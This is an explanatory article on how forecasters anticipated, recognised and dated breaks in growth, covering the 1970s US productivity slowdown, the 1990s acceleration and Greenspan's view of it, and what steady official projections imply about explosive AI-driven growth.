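# How well macroeconomic forecasters have anticipated breaks in growth

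## What is a structural break in growth, and what would it mean to forecast one?

A structural break in growth is a lasting change in an economy's average growth rate. Economists measure growth as the yearly percentage change in real gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. Governments need to know how fast GDP will grow over the next decade because tax revenue and the burden of public debt depend on it, so official bodies publish long-run projections, which they make mainly by extending recent trends. This works well enough in most decades, but several times growth has departed from its earlier trend. Industrialization took economies from almost no growth to sustained growth. American productivity growth slowed sharply after 1973 and picked up again in the mid-1990s, and growth in many rich countries stayed low for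 years after the 2008 financial crisis.

### Productivity, potential output and trend

An economy can produce more because people work more hours or because each hour yields more. Output per hour worked is called labour productivity. If a bakery buys a second oven and the same bakers make more bread in the same hours, their labour productivity rises. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with labour and capital together, so the new oven counts as an input, and TFP rises only if the bakery gets more bread from the ovens and bakers it has, say through a better recipe or rota. Statisticians can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as a residual, the part of output growth that changes in capital and labour don't explain (Congressional Research Service, *Productivity Growth*, 2025). If they miscount the hours or the ovens, the error ends up in TFP.

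Potential output is the amount an economy can sustain without rising inflation. Actual output falls below it in recessions and can exceed it in booms. Trend growth is the growth rate after temporary swings average out. Potential output and trend growth are both estimates, and they change when statistical agencies revise the data.

Annual swings in growth are large compared with the trend. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, put the trend growth of American output per hour at about 3% a year through the mid-1960s, about 1.5% in the 1970s and nearly 3% again from the late 1990s. They also found that the standard deviation of annual growth, roughly how far a typical year is from the average, was about as big as these shifts. One strong year is therefore weak evidence that the trend has risen.

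### Why one percentage point matters

Growth compounds, so small differences in the rate become large differences in the size of an economy over time. An economy growing at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, or about 70 divided by the rate in percent.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 10 years (start = 1) | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 1.10 | 1.35 |
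| 2% | 35 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | about 2,600 |

If output per hour grows at 1% a year, it rises by about half over a forty-year career, and at 2% it more than doubles. Over a government's ten-year budget, an economy growing at 1% a year expands by 10% and one growing at 2% expands by 22%, with tax revenue rising roughly in line.

### Breaks, recessions and one-off gains

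People easily confuse structural breaks with turning points, which are the starts and ends of recessions, partly because the two sometimes occur together. An economy with an output of 100 that grows at 2% a year produces 122 after ten years. If it has a recession in year three and then recovers fully, it still produces 122. If its trend growth instead drops to 1% from the start, it produces only 110, although output never falls. That break might go unnoticed for most of the decade, while the recession would be widely reported. The Congressional Research Service takes the textbook view that even a slump in spending deep enough to cause a recession doesn't change the economy's long-term path. The years after 2008 cast doubt on that view. Still, forecasters can miss either kind of event without missing the other. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic and budget projections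 for the US Congress, lists them separately in a review of its own forecasting record. CBO (2023) named business-cycle turning points and changes in labour productivity trends among the main sources of error, both for itself and for every other forecaster in the comparison.

A one-off gain in productivity is hard to tell from a break in growth. Suppose a new technology makes an economy 5% more productive, once, and firms take five years to adopt it. Growth runs about one percentage point higher in each of those years and then returns to its old rate. During those five years, the growth figures look the same as they would in a permanent one-point acceleration. Economists also have no agreed minimum for how long a change in growth must last to count as a break. They routinely treat the acceleration of the mid-1990s as one, though it was over in about a decade.

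Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) argue in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that a badly specified model rarely causes forecast failure by itself, but a break that shifts a variable's average level does. A crude model fitted to past data will usually get the average about right, so its errors tend to cancel out while the average stays the same. Once the average moves, its forecasts miss in the same direction year after year.

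### Anticipating, recognising and dating

"Did forecasters see it coming?" runs together three achievements of very different difficulty.

To anticipate a break is to forecast it before it starts. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, set out six conditions for doing so. The break must be predictable, with causes that precede it; information about those causes must exist; forecasters must have that information when they make the forecast; their model must use it; they must have a workable method of choosing that model over its rivals; and the forecast must be accurate enough to be useful, with a margin of error that reflects its real uncertainty. They illustrate this with the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. Nobody had the information to predict the earthquake, but once it had happened, sensors of a type already used in the Pacific could have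 warned coasts in the tsunami's path.

Castle and colleagues separate the regular forces that economic models contain, such as prices and incomes, from the causes of sudden shifts, which may lie in law, politics, technology or war. For example, economists modelled Britain's demand for money from prices, incomes and interest rates, but had no variable for the 1984 legislation that changed the relationship by letting banks pay interest on current accounts. Adding another economic indicator helps only if it shifts early enough before the break. Investment figures, for instance, can help forecast a productivity break only if investment jumps well before productivity does. Writing in 2011, Castle and colleagues had no clear-cut example of an economic break that someone had forecast.

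Recognising a break means identifying it while it is under way, using the data available at the time. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) attempts this with a regime-switching model, which treats history as alternating between periods of high and low average growth and estimates the probability of being in each. It put the probability that the United States was in a high-growth period in the last quarter of 2025 at about 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. American firms had been investing heavily in AI equipment, which raises output per hour directly but need not raise TFP. That is an obvious explanation for the gap between the two measures, but it does not settle whether a break has begun.

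Dating a break means establishing afterwards that it happened and when. Since the 1980s econometricians have developed tests for a break at an unknown date and methods of estimating that date. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, reviewed them and applied them to productivity in American manufacturing. Hindsight makes dating a break easier, but a break can still be hard to confirm decades later. Edge and colleagues tested for a single break in American labour productivity using data to 2003, thirty years after the slowdown. For the whole business sector the p-value was about 1%, meaning that a result that strong would occur about one time in a hundred if there had been no break. For the business sector excluding farms it was about 10%, which most economists would consider too weak to establish a break. Single-break tests do poorly when growth falls and later recovers,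 as American growth had, which probably explains some of the weakness.

Success at dating a break is not evidence of success at the other two. Economists now place the start of the 1990s acceleration in the mid-1990s with some confidence, but that does not mean anyone could have announced it in 1994.

### Who makes the forecasts

Six forecasters supply most of the record.

- CBO is nonpartisan and projects the economy ten years ahead, mainly as an input to its projections of the federal budget.
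- The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) advises the US president and publishes its outlook in the annual *Economic Report of the President*.
- The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs, collects forecasts mostly from private-sector economists and has included a question on long-run productivity growth since 1992.
- The staff of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, prepare forecasts for the committee that sets interest rates, and the public sees them only after about five years.
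- The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes forecasts for nearly every country in its *World Economic Outlook*.
- The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the British government's official forecasts since 2010.

Some of these forecasters are closer to politics than others. The CEA makes the administration's forecast with the Treasury and the White House budget office, and the three are usually called the Troika (Chinn, *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast*, 2026). In the White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026), a chapter of that year's *Economic Report*, the administration expected real GDP to grow by 3.0% a year over the eleven-year budget window. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. After a decade, the economy would be about 12% larger at the higher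 rate than at the lower one.

### How CBO builds a ten-year projection

CBO starts from potential output. According to Betz (2025), in *CBO's Economic Forecast*, the agency estimates it with a growth model of the type that the economist Robert Solow introduced in the 1950s, from three main ingredients: the potential labour force, the flow of services from the capital stock, and potential TFP in the business sector outside farming. In the textbook version of such a model they combine as

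growth of output = growth of TFP + a × growth of capital + (1 − a) × growth of labour,

where a is the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital. With made-up but realistic numbers, a capital share of 0.3, TFP growth of 1.0%, capital growth of 2.5% and labour growth of 0.5% give 1.0 + 0.75 + 0.35 = 2.1% a year.

CBO uses a second model, of actual output, to project cyclical movements around potential output for roughly the first half of the ten-year period. For the later years it leaves the cycle out and bases its projection on potential output alone. Its growth projection for the mid-2030s is therefore in effect a projection of potential growth. In February 2026 CBO projected that potential output would grow by 2.1% a year from 2026 to 2030 and 1.8% a year from 2031 to 2036. The decline comes from slower growth in potential output per member of the labour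 force.

A break in growth would have to come from labour, capital or total factor productivity (TFP). The labour force is the most predictable of the three, since almost everyone who will be working in ten years is already alive, though changes in immigration can make forecasts wrong. Capital can lift growth for a while, but in a Solow model each additional machine adds less than the one before, so investment alone cannot keep growth high. That leaves TFP, where an extra percentage point of growth raises output growth by one point at once and, in the textbook model, by about 1.4 points in total eventually, because a faster-growing economy also accumulates capital faster.

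Betz describes CBO's projection of long-run TFP growth as a weighted average of TFP growth over the past 25 years. If the weights were equal, a one-percentage-point rise in TFP growth would raise the average by 0.04 points after one year and by 0.2 after five. A break would therefore appear in the projection early only if CBO's staff decided to add it. They adjust the projection for policies or economic changes that depart significantly from the experience of those 25 years. They have made such adjustments for immigration and research spending, and now make a modest one for AI, which, according to Fortune (2026), leaves output 1% higher in 2036 than it would otherwise be.

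In the late 1990s, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had to decide whether a pickup in total factor productivity (TFP) growth was permanent. TFP growth had averaged 0.8% a year from 1973 to 1994 and then, on later data, 1.3% from 1994 to 1999. *CBO's Revised Method for Estimating and Projecting Potential TFP*, a January 2005 background paper by Arnold, explains that CBO could treat the pickup as permanent and project very fast growth for ten years, or treat it as temporary and project much less. CBO judged that much of it was temporary. No formula could have made that judgement, because the figures up to 1999 were compatible with both answers.

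### Steady growth as evidence about AI

This record is now also used in the debate over how much AI will change the economy. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the world's combined GDP. Following Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson defines transformative AI as AI that drives world growth to 20–30% a year, about ten times the present rate. A structural break of that size would be far larger than any in the American record, where growth shifted by one or two percentage points.

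The first argument against expecting explosive growth of 30% a year is the modern trend. Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at about 2% a year for some 150 years, through electricity, cars and computers, and extending that trend gives nothing close to 30%. Davidson also considered a longer series, in which world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Extending that pattern leads to explosive growth within decades, though the early figures are much less reliable than the modern ones. Davidson put some weight on both series and judged explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

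CBO projects that US growth will average 1.8% through 2036. If that is right, there will be no explosive growth in the United States by the mid-2030s. But the projection is limited evidence against an explosive acceleration, because CBO (2026) aims its projections at the middle of the range of likely outcomes. An agency that thought there was a one in ten chance of such an acceleration could publish almost the same figure as an agency that thought there was none. CBO's margins of error don't account for that chance either, because CBO bases them on the size of its past errors. In 2023, CBO used this method to estimate a two-thirds chance that growth would average between 0.6% and 3.1% over the following five years, but none of the errors behind that range came from a period of explosive growth.

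Surveys of experts have a similar limitation. In the most comprehensive one that Davidson found on growth to 2100, every respondent thought it at least 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. Smooth curves fitted to their answers imply a chance of explosive growth far below 1%. But the organisers had shown respondents only twentieth-century growth figures, and the questionnaire did not let them comment on outcomes they considered less than 10% likely.

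## Did anyone foresee the productivity slowdown after 1973?

The slowdown roughly halved the growth of American output per hour, from about 3% a year to about 1.5%. After ten years at the lower rate, an hour's work produces about 14% less than it would have at the higher rate. The figures available at the time showed an even sharper slowdown. Around 1980 William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, reported that output per hour in private business had grown by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 but only 0.6% a year from 1973 to 1979.

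Nobody seems to have predicted a slowdown as large as the one after 1973. Nordhaus came closest in 1972, when he noticed that productivity growth had already slowed and projected that it would stay low. Most other forecasters spent the decade expecting the old trend to return.

### Long-range projections of the 1960s

Forecasters in the 1960s had good reasons for optimism. Output per hour had grown 2.4% a year between 1929 and 1957, up from 1.7% between 1899 and 1929, and pessimists had recently been badly wrong. Many economists feared at the end of the Second World War that the American economy would stagnate, and Fogel (2005) found that forecasts from that time were uniformly too gloomy. The popular worry of the 1960s was that automation would raise productivity too fast.

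One of the best-known projections came from Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. In *Toward the Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener (1967) projected that American output per head, about $3,560 in 1965, could exceed $15,000 by 2000 or, with much slower growth, stay below $5,000. Those figures imply growth of about 4.2% and 1.0% a year. Kahn and Wiener's best estimate for growth in total output was near the top of a range from about 2.2% to 5.1% a year.

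Output per head actually grew by a little over 2% a year, which would have brought it to roughly $8,000 at 1965 prices. That growth rate was within the forecast range of 1% to 4%, but such a wide range excludes very little, and the best estimate was much too high.

Kahn and Wiener called their projection "surprise-free". They assumed that existing trends would continue, and ruled out war, depression and economic stagnation in the established nations, as well as a China growing at 10% a year. They acknowledged that a third of a century without surprises would itself be very surprising, and that someone making such a projection in 1900 or 1933 would have missed most of what followed. But they were confident about growth because they believed governments had learned to keep economies stable and expanding. They therefore included a lasting slowdown only as the bottom of a range, without giving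 a cause or date.

Kahn and Wiener's technology forecasts were more accurate in computing and communications, the field that mattered most for later growth. They had also listed 100 innovations that they expected by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but that about 80% of those on computers and communications were correct. The list included home computers, pocket telephones and the widespread use of computers in business. Kahn and Wiener were therefore largely right about computing but still badly overestimated growth.

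The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US government's main source of employment data, projected the economy of 1980 three times, in 1970, 1973 and 1976. *An evaluation of BLS' projections of 1980 industry employment* (Tschetter, 1984) found that BLS had underestimated total employment by 4.0%, 0.9% and 1.4% respectively. These errors were small partly because larger ones cancelled out. BLS expected too few women to look for work, which made its projected labour force too small. But it also assumed that the economy would move steadily towards full employment, and its projected unemployment rates for 1980 were between 1.7 and 3.2 percentage points too low.

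An accurate forecast of total employment therefore did not show that BLS had understood how the economy was changing. Saunders (1992), in *BLS employment projections for 1990*, found a similar problem in the bureau's next round of projections, concluding that they improved as the target year approached but often failed to foresee major structural shifts.

### A slowdown already visible in 1972

Economists usually date the slowdown to 1973. A year earlier, Nordhaus (1972), in *The Recent Productivity Slowdown*, showed that productivity growth was already falling. After correcting for booms and recessions, he put growth in output per hour at 3.20% a year from 1948 to 1955, 2.54% from 1955 to 1965 and 2.03% from 1965 to 1971.

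Nordhaus wanted to know whether productivity was growing more slowly within industries or whether work was moving between them in a way that lowered the average. He divided the economy into twelve industries, assumed that productivity in each had grown at its own constant rate since 1948, and calculated how the changing mix of industries would affect the national figure. The changing mix alone accounted for 0.90 of the 1.17 percentage-point fall in productivity growth.

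Agriculture was a large part of the explanation. In 1948 farms accounted for 18% of all hours worked, and an hour of farm work produced about a third as much as the average hour. Each worker who left a farm for a factory raised the national average, even if neither the farm nor the factory became more efficient. By 1971 farms accounted for only 5% of hours, so this source of growth had nearly run out. Finance and real estate contributed about as much to the fall as agriculture did, but Nordhaus thought this was mainly a measurement problem. About 41% of that sector's output was the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves, which involves no labour.

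Among other explanations, he considered a shortage of capital, but this didn't fit because firms had invested heavily in the late 1960s while productivity growth was falling. He extended his calculation to 1980 and projected productivity growth of about 2.1% a year from 1971 to 1980, compared with 2.6% from 1948 to 1971.

George Perry of the Brookings Institution had projected productivity growth of 2.86% a year for 1970–80. He agreed that recent growth had been slow, but attributed part of the slowdown to the growing share of women and young people in the workforce, whose lower wages he took as a sign of lower productivity. Once that share stabilised, he expected growth to rise back towards its postwar average. Nordhaus, looking at the same few years, expected slow growth to last because he thought the shift towards low-productivity industries would continue.

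The discussion that Brookings published with the paper shows how open the question was. Robert Solow pointed out that the low-productivity industries in Nordhaus's account employed many of the women in Perry's, and wondered whether the data were good enough to settle the matter. Arthur Okun reported that the growth accountant Edward Denison and others thought the slowdown might be an unusually strong effect of the business cycle, with little long-term significance. Beatrice Vaccara of the Bureau of Economic Analysis had probably the most worrying evidence. Her group had divided the economy into 65 industries and found a slowdown inside most of them. Changes in the mix of industries explained only about 45% of the total slowdown, so more than half of it would not obviously end once the workforce and the industry mix stabilized.

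Nordhaus recognised a slowdown that had already been under way for at least six years, rather than anticipating one. He did correctly forecast that growth would not soon return to its old rate, which Perry and the government got wrong. But he expected only a slight further decline, from 2.2% a year in his model for 1965–71 to 2.1% for the rest of the decade. His method could not have produced a much larger fall, because it held productivity growth within each industry constant.

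Nordhaus also projected that employment would grow by about 1.6% a year. By Tschetter's figures, it grew by 2.2% a year from 1972 to 1980, so the two errors partly cancelled out in his projection of total output.

### How the official estimate came down

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, took until 1977 to reach the estimate of trend growth that Nordhaus had published in 1972. Edge and colleagues collected the council's estimates from the *Economic Report of the President*, which contained none in 1972, 1973, 1975 or 1976.

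| Published | Forecaster | Growth in output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 and 1971 | CEA | 2.8 |
| 1971 | Perry, for 1970–80 | 2.9 |
| 1972 | Nordhaus, for 1971–80 | 2.1 |
| 1974 | CEA | 2.4 |
| 1977 and 1978 | CEA | 2.1 |
| 1979 and 1980 | CEA | 1.5 |

Almost half of the total reduction came in 1979, about six years after the usual date of the break. Some delay was reasonable, because output per hour normally weakens in a recession and recovers afterwards, so the deep recession of 1973–75 could explain the poor figures. That explanation became hard to defend only when growth stayed low during the recovery.

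The CEA's cut in early 1974 is more puzzling, because it came before the worst figures. Edge and colleagues also built a simple rule that updates the trend from past growth alone, and with the data available in January 1974 it gives a slightly higher trend than in 1970. The CEA must have had some other reason to lower its estimate. Evidence like Nordhaus's may have persuaded it, but we can't tell from the estimates alone.

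Academic economists were no quicker. Edge and colleagues describe Perry as still very optimistic about the trend in 1977. In 1978 Clark, a member of the CEA's staff, published a detailed analysis of the evidence for a slowdown and its possible causes. A consensus began to form only at the end of the decade, with work such as Denison's *Accounting for Slower Economic Growth* (1979). Denison had argued in 1972 that there was no slowdown to explain. According to Kendrick, an economist at George Washington University who drew on Denison's estimates, most of the series in the book stopped in 1976, so the consensus forming in 1979 was largely about what had happened three or more years earlier.

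In November 2002 CBO likewise wrote that forecasters in the middle and late 1970s, itself included, had continued to assume the productivity trend of the previous two decades. It found that its five-year forecasts from the late 1970s had overestimated output growth by about 3 percentage points a year, though nine months earlier it had put the error at about 2 points. Both figures are larger than the fall in productivity growth. The recessions of the early 1980s, which occurred during the period of most of those forecasts, probably explain much of the difference.

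### Slack that was not there

A small error in estimating trend productivity growth becomes a large error in estimated potential output if it lasts. Suppose output per hour is growing at 1.5% a year while officials believe its trend is 2.8%. After five years, their estimate of potential output is about 6.6% too high. An economy already producing all it can sustain then appears to be about 6% below its potential.

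The output gap is the difference between actual and potential output. When output is below potential, a central bank can usually cut interest rates to raise spending and employment without much risk of inflation. If output only appears to be below potential, the extra spending mostly raises prices. Under a rule of thumb that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, a central bank sets its interest rate half a percentage point lower for each percent that output is below potential. Overestimating the shortfall by 6 percentage points would therefore make the rate 3 points too low.

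The official estimate of potential output growth in 1972 was 4.3% a year, while Nordhaus projected about 3.4%, with a 95% range of 2.9% to 4.1%. Extended to 1980, the official path would have ended about 8% above his. Potential output was also officially defined as output at 4% unemployment. Nordhaus calculated that using the postwar average of 4.7% instead would by itself lower potential output by 1.4%.

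Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, used errors of this kind to explain the high inflation of the 1970s. Economists had mostly judged the Federal Reserve's decisions using revised data, which showed much less slack than policymakers had believed there was. Orphanides instead used the estimates officials had at the time, and found that the Federal Reserve had responded to expected inflation about as strongly before 1979 as it did afterwards, when inflation came down. In his account, the mistake was to react too strongly to an output gap that officials had badly overestimated.

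Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler offered the main rival explanation. They estimated that before 1979 the Federal Reserve typically raised interest rates by less than the rise in expected inflation. The real cost of borrowing, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation, therefore fell when it needed to rise. Such a policy would let inflation build up even if the central bank measured the output gap perfectly. Orphanides replied that this apparent weakness largely disappears when the estimates use the data policymakers had at the time. The disagreement is therefore partly about which data to use, and both a weak response to expected inflation and a mismeasured output gap could have contributed.

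Nordhaus's paper also makes it harder to treat the error as unavoidable, because it gave a lower estimate of potential growth in 1972, before most of the damage was done. But officials who read it would still have had to choose its estimate over Perry's, and the data through 1971 gave them no decisive reason to do so.

### Could anyone have known the cause?

Whether anyone could have anticipated the slowdown depends on its cause, which economists still dispute. Nordhaus returned to the subject about three decades later in *Retrospective on the 1970s Productivity Slowdown*, using industry data going back to 1948. He found that the slowdown still appeared after all the revisions to the data, and that it was concentrated in the industries that used the most energy and suffered most from the oil shocks. *The Productivity Slowdown of the 1970s* (2005), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary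 of his study, lists pipelines, car repair, and oil and gas extraction among the industries that slowed most.

If energy prices were the main cause of the slowdown, a forecaster in 1972 would have needed to predict the oil embargo of October 1973 and the price rises that followed, which no model of productivity could have done. But energy prices can't easily explain why the slowdown lasted so long. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, yet productivity growth stayed low for almost another decade.

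Other explanations rely on causes that were easier to see coming. *The baby boomers and the productivity slowdown* (Vandenbroucke, 2021) links the slowdown to the large generation born after the war. Anyone with the birth statistics could have predicted roughly when that generation would start work. Perry took young workers into account, but he expected their effect to fade and growth to recover. Some economists argue instead that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, such as electric power and the internal combustion engine, had delivered most of their gains by the early 1970s. Forecasters knew about those inventions but had no way of telling when the gains would run out, and the productivity figures gave little sign of it before the late 1960s.

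## How soon was the productivity acceleration of the 1990s recognised?

By 1995 forecasters had fully built the slowdown of the 1970s into their projections. They expected output per hour to grow by between 1.2% and 1.6% a year in the long run, about as fast as it had grown since 1973. Economists usually date the acceleration to the last quarter of that year. On the data available in January 2004, output per hour outside farming grew by an average of 1.4% a year from 1990 to 1995 and 2.4% a year from 1996 to 2000. Forecasters took about four years to raise their projections by a similar amount. They were also late to notice when growth slowed again around 2004.

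Edge and colleagues collected the long-run projections that CBO, the CEA and the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) published each January or February. The figures are for growth in output per hour, in percent a year.

| Forecaster | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| CEA | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
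| SPF (mean) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

In early 1999, more than three years after the acceleration began, forecasts of long-run productivity growth from the Council of Economic Advisers and the Survey of Professional Forecasters were only 0.1 percentage points higher than in 1995. The Congressional Budget Office had already raised its forecast by half a point. All three forecasts rose most in 2000. Academic economists were no faster. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, put the trend at 1.1% in 1997, the average of the previous 23 years. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University raised his estimate from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003.

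After the 2001 recession, the forecasters also cut their estimates by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. Output per hour then grew by 4.8% in 2002 and 4.2% in 2003, the two best years of the boom.

### What the early figures concealed

Part of the delay came from the statistics. Edge and colleagues also recorded each year's growth as estimated the following January and as estimated in January 2004.

| Year | Growth as of the following January, % | Growth as of January 2004, % |
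|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1996 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 1997 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 1998 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 1999 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 2000 | 4.4 | 2.8 |

Early estimates of productivity growth were most misleading for 1996. In January 1997 the official data put growth at 0.2% for 1995 and 0.7% for 1996, which looked more like a further slowdown than a boom. Two years later, revisions had raised the 1996 figure to 2.5%. The early estimate for 2000 was too high and made the boom look much stronger than it was. Anderson and Kliesen (2006), in *1990s Acceleration in Labor Productivity*, concluded that revisions were sometimes large enough to reverse economists' first judgements about whether productivity was speeding up or slowing down.

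In late 1999 government statisticians also began counting software as investment, which is part of GDP, instead of as a running cost like electricity. After this and other changes, estimated average productivity growth for 1989–95 rose from 0.89% in the September 1996 data to 1.40% in the February 2000 data, according to the FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026).

Those years mostly came before the acceleration, though. The changes in method raised measured GDP growth by 0.4 percentage points a year for 1987–94 but by only 0.2 points for 1995–98, so taken alone they made the acceleration look smaller. They still raised growth in both periods, and when the SPF asked its members how the revision affected their long-run forecasts, the average answer was an increase of about 0.2 points. The SPF projection rose by 0.7 points in early 2000, so more than a quarter of that rise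 probably came from the revised accounts rather than a change in forecasters' views.

Forecasters would have been slow to recognise the acceleration even with better data. Edge and colleagues built an updating rule that adds 11.5% of each year's growth surprise to the estimated trend. With the data available at the time, the rule gives 1.3% in 1995, 1.0% in 1997 and 1.9% in 2000, much like the published forecasts. With revised data the dip disappears, but the estimate still rises only from 1.7% to 1.9% between 1995 and 2000. Bad data therefore explain why forecasters saw no acceleration until 1998 and then changed their minds so abruptly, but even with perfect data, updating at that pace would have captured only a small part of the break by 2000.

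### Greenspan's argument

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, is the best-known exception. For *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)*, Anderson and Kliesen (2010) read two decades of transcripts from the committee that sets American interest rates, and concluded that Greenspan recognised the acceleration before the Federal Reserve's staff and private forecasters did.

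In December 1995 Greenspan suggested to the committee, as a hypothesis, that information technology was changing how businesses worked on a scale seen perhaps once in fifty or a hundred years, but that the change didn't appear in the productivity figures because "the data are lousy". He said nobody would know whether this was right for another five to ten years.

Some of the evidence came from company orders for high-tech equipment, which had risen in 1993, when the economy was sluggish. This suggested that managers expected unusually high returns from the equipment. Profits provided more direct evidence. A firm's labour cost per unit of output rises by roughly the growth of hourly pay minus the growth of output per hour. When that cost rises, the firm must either raise prices or accept a thinner margin. In the mid-1990s hourly pay and profit margins were both rising while prices rose little,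 which is hard to explain unless output per hour was growing faster than the official figures showed. By the end of 1998 the official data for non-financial corporations fitted this account closely. Over that year pay per hour grew by 4.0%, output per hour by 3.8% and unit labour costs by 0.2%.

Greenspan also asked the staff to look at productivity sector by sector. Slifman and Corrado (1996), in *Decomposition of Productivity and Unit Costs*, started from the official estimate that output per hour in private business had grown by about 1.25% a year since 1973. In non-financial corporations, about two-thirds of the total, it had grown by 1.75% a year, which implied almost no growth in the remaining third for over two decades. Among unincorporated businesses outside farming, such as partnerships and sole traders, measured productivity had fallen by about 0.5% a year since 1980.

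Yet the owners of these businesses were earning as large a share of income as before. Slifman and Corrado thought it unlikely that firms could grow less efficient for twenty years and avoid bankruptcy, let alone stay as profitable. They suspected that statisticians were overstating price rises in services. If a law firm's fees rise by 5% and statisticians treat all of that as inflation when part of it pays for better work, they record too little output. When Slifman and Corrado assumed that productivity had been flat in 17 service industries where the official data showed it falling, aggregate productivity growth came out nearly half a percentage point a year higher.

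Government statisticians and some academics were unconvinced. Wessel (1996), in *Fed Study Bolsters Greenspan's Optimistic Outlook on Economy*, reported that Edwin Dean, who oversaw the productivity figures at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, objected to how the study combined production data with separately collected income data. Other economists pointed out that errors in individual sectors can cancel out. For example, when a car maker hires an outside firm to clean its factory, this changes the split between manufacturing and services but not necessarily the national total. Barry Bosworth of the Brookings Institution was wary of the source because Federal Reserve economists would find it hard to publish an argument that Greenspan disagreed with.

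The study covered more than two decades of growth. A constant understatement of half a point would have lowered measured growth in 1976 as much as in 1996, so it could not show whether growth had recently changed. Slifman and Corrado took no position on a recent acceleration, and in public Greenspan was much more cautious about that claim than about the general mismeasurement. Dean Baker later argued in The American Prospect that if the statistics understated productivity growth, they also understated GDP growth, so the error alone gave no reason to think the economy had extra room to expand.

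The study did contain one hint about recent productivity growth. In principle, the economy's total production and total income should be equal. Measured production was $58 billion higher than measured income in 1993, but by the second quarter of 1996 income was $51 billion higher. Productivity measured from incomes had therefore been growing faster than the headline figures showed.

### What the staff answered

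When Greenspan pressed the Federal Reserve's staff in August 1992, they cited their experience with similar arguments in the 1980s as a reason for caution. In 1984 Paul Volcker, Greenspan's predecessor, and Frank Morris of the Boston Fed had argued that a boom in electronic equipment promised faster productivity growth. In 1986 Wayne Angell, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, had argued that nobody really knew how to measure productivity in services. The staff kept their estimate of the trend at a little over 1%, and they were right. Productivity growth averaged 1.4% a year in the 1980s, according to the data as they stood in 2010.

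They kept their estimate of trend productivity growth low well into the acceleration. In February 1997 they estimated that productivity had just grown at an annual rate of 2.5%, but still cut their estimate of the trend from 1.1% to 0.9%. Later that year they described the strong figures as a "spurt", the usual result of a surge in demand. Once they began raising their trend estimate, they raised it further than almost anyone else. It reached 1.5% in May 1998, 1.9% in March 1999, 3% in February 2000 and 3.5% that August, when newly published data showed recent growth of 5% to 6%. Later revisions removed much of that growth, and by the end of 2001 they expected only 1.5% for 2002.

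The staff also disagreed with Greenspan about how faster productivity growth would affect inflation. If people expect higher incomes and profits, share prices rise and households and firms spend more, possibly before the economy can produce more. Inflation could then rise for a time, so someone could accept that productivity growth had picked up and still want higher interest rates.

### Skill or luck?

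By the second half of 1996, with unemployment falling, a substantial minority of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee wanted to raise interest rates. Greenspan persuaded them to wait, and inflation stayed low. The data published at the time did not support his case. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026), the first estimates showed annual productivity growth dropping from 3.4% to 0.4% between the third quarters of 1995 and 1996. Revised data show it rising from 1.6% to 2.5%.

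Greenspan's view was more than a lucky guess. He had evidence from several sources, and he explained how the boom worked and why it did not show up in the official data. Later revisions supported him on both the level and the direction of growth.

But he had been seeing a productivity boom for some time. In March 1993 he told the committee that productivity was picking up substantially and that he suspected the change was "basically real". Over the next three years, according to data available in January 2004, productivity grew by an average of only 0.8% a year. If the acceleration had come in 1999 instead of 1995, he would have looked like another official misled by anecdotes about computers. Volcker, Morris and Angell had used much the same kinds of evidence in the 1980s and had been wrong.

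Greenspan also stayed optimistic for too long. In October 1999 he argued that the rate of productivity growth had been rising since 1995, and in May 2000 that it might be as much as four times the 1.5% the staff were projecting. In the 2004 data, productivity growth was 2.6% in 1998, 2.7% in 1999 and 2.8% in 2000, so it had roughly levelled off.

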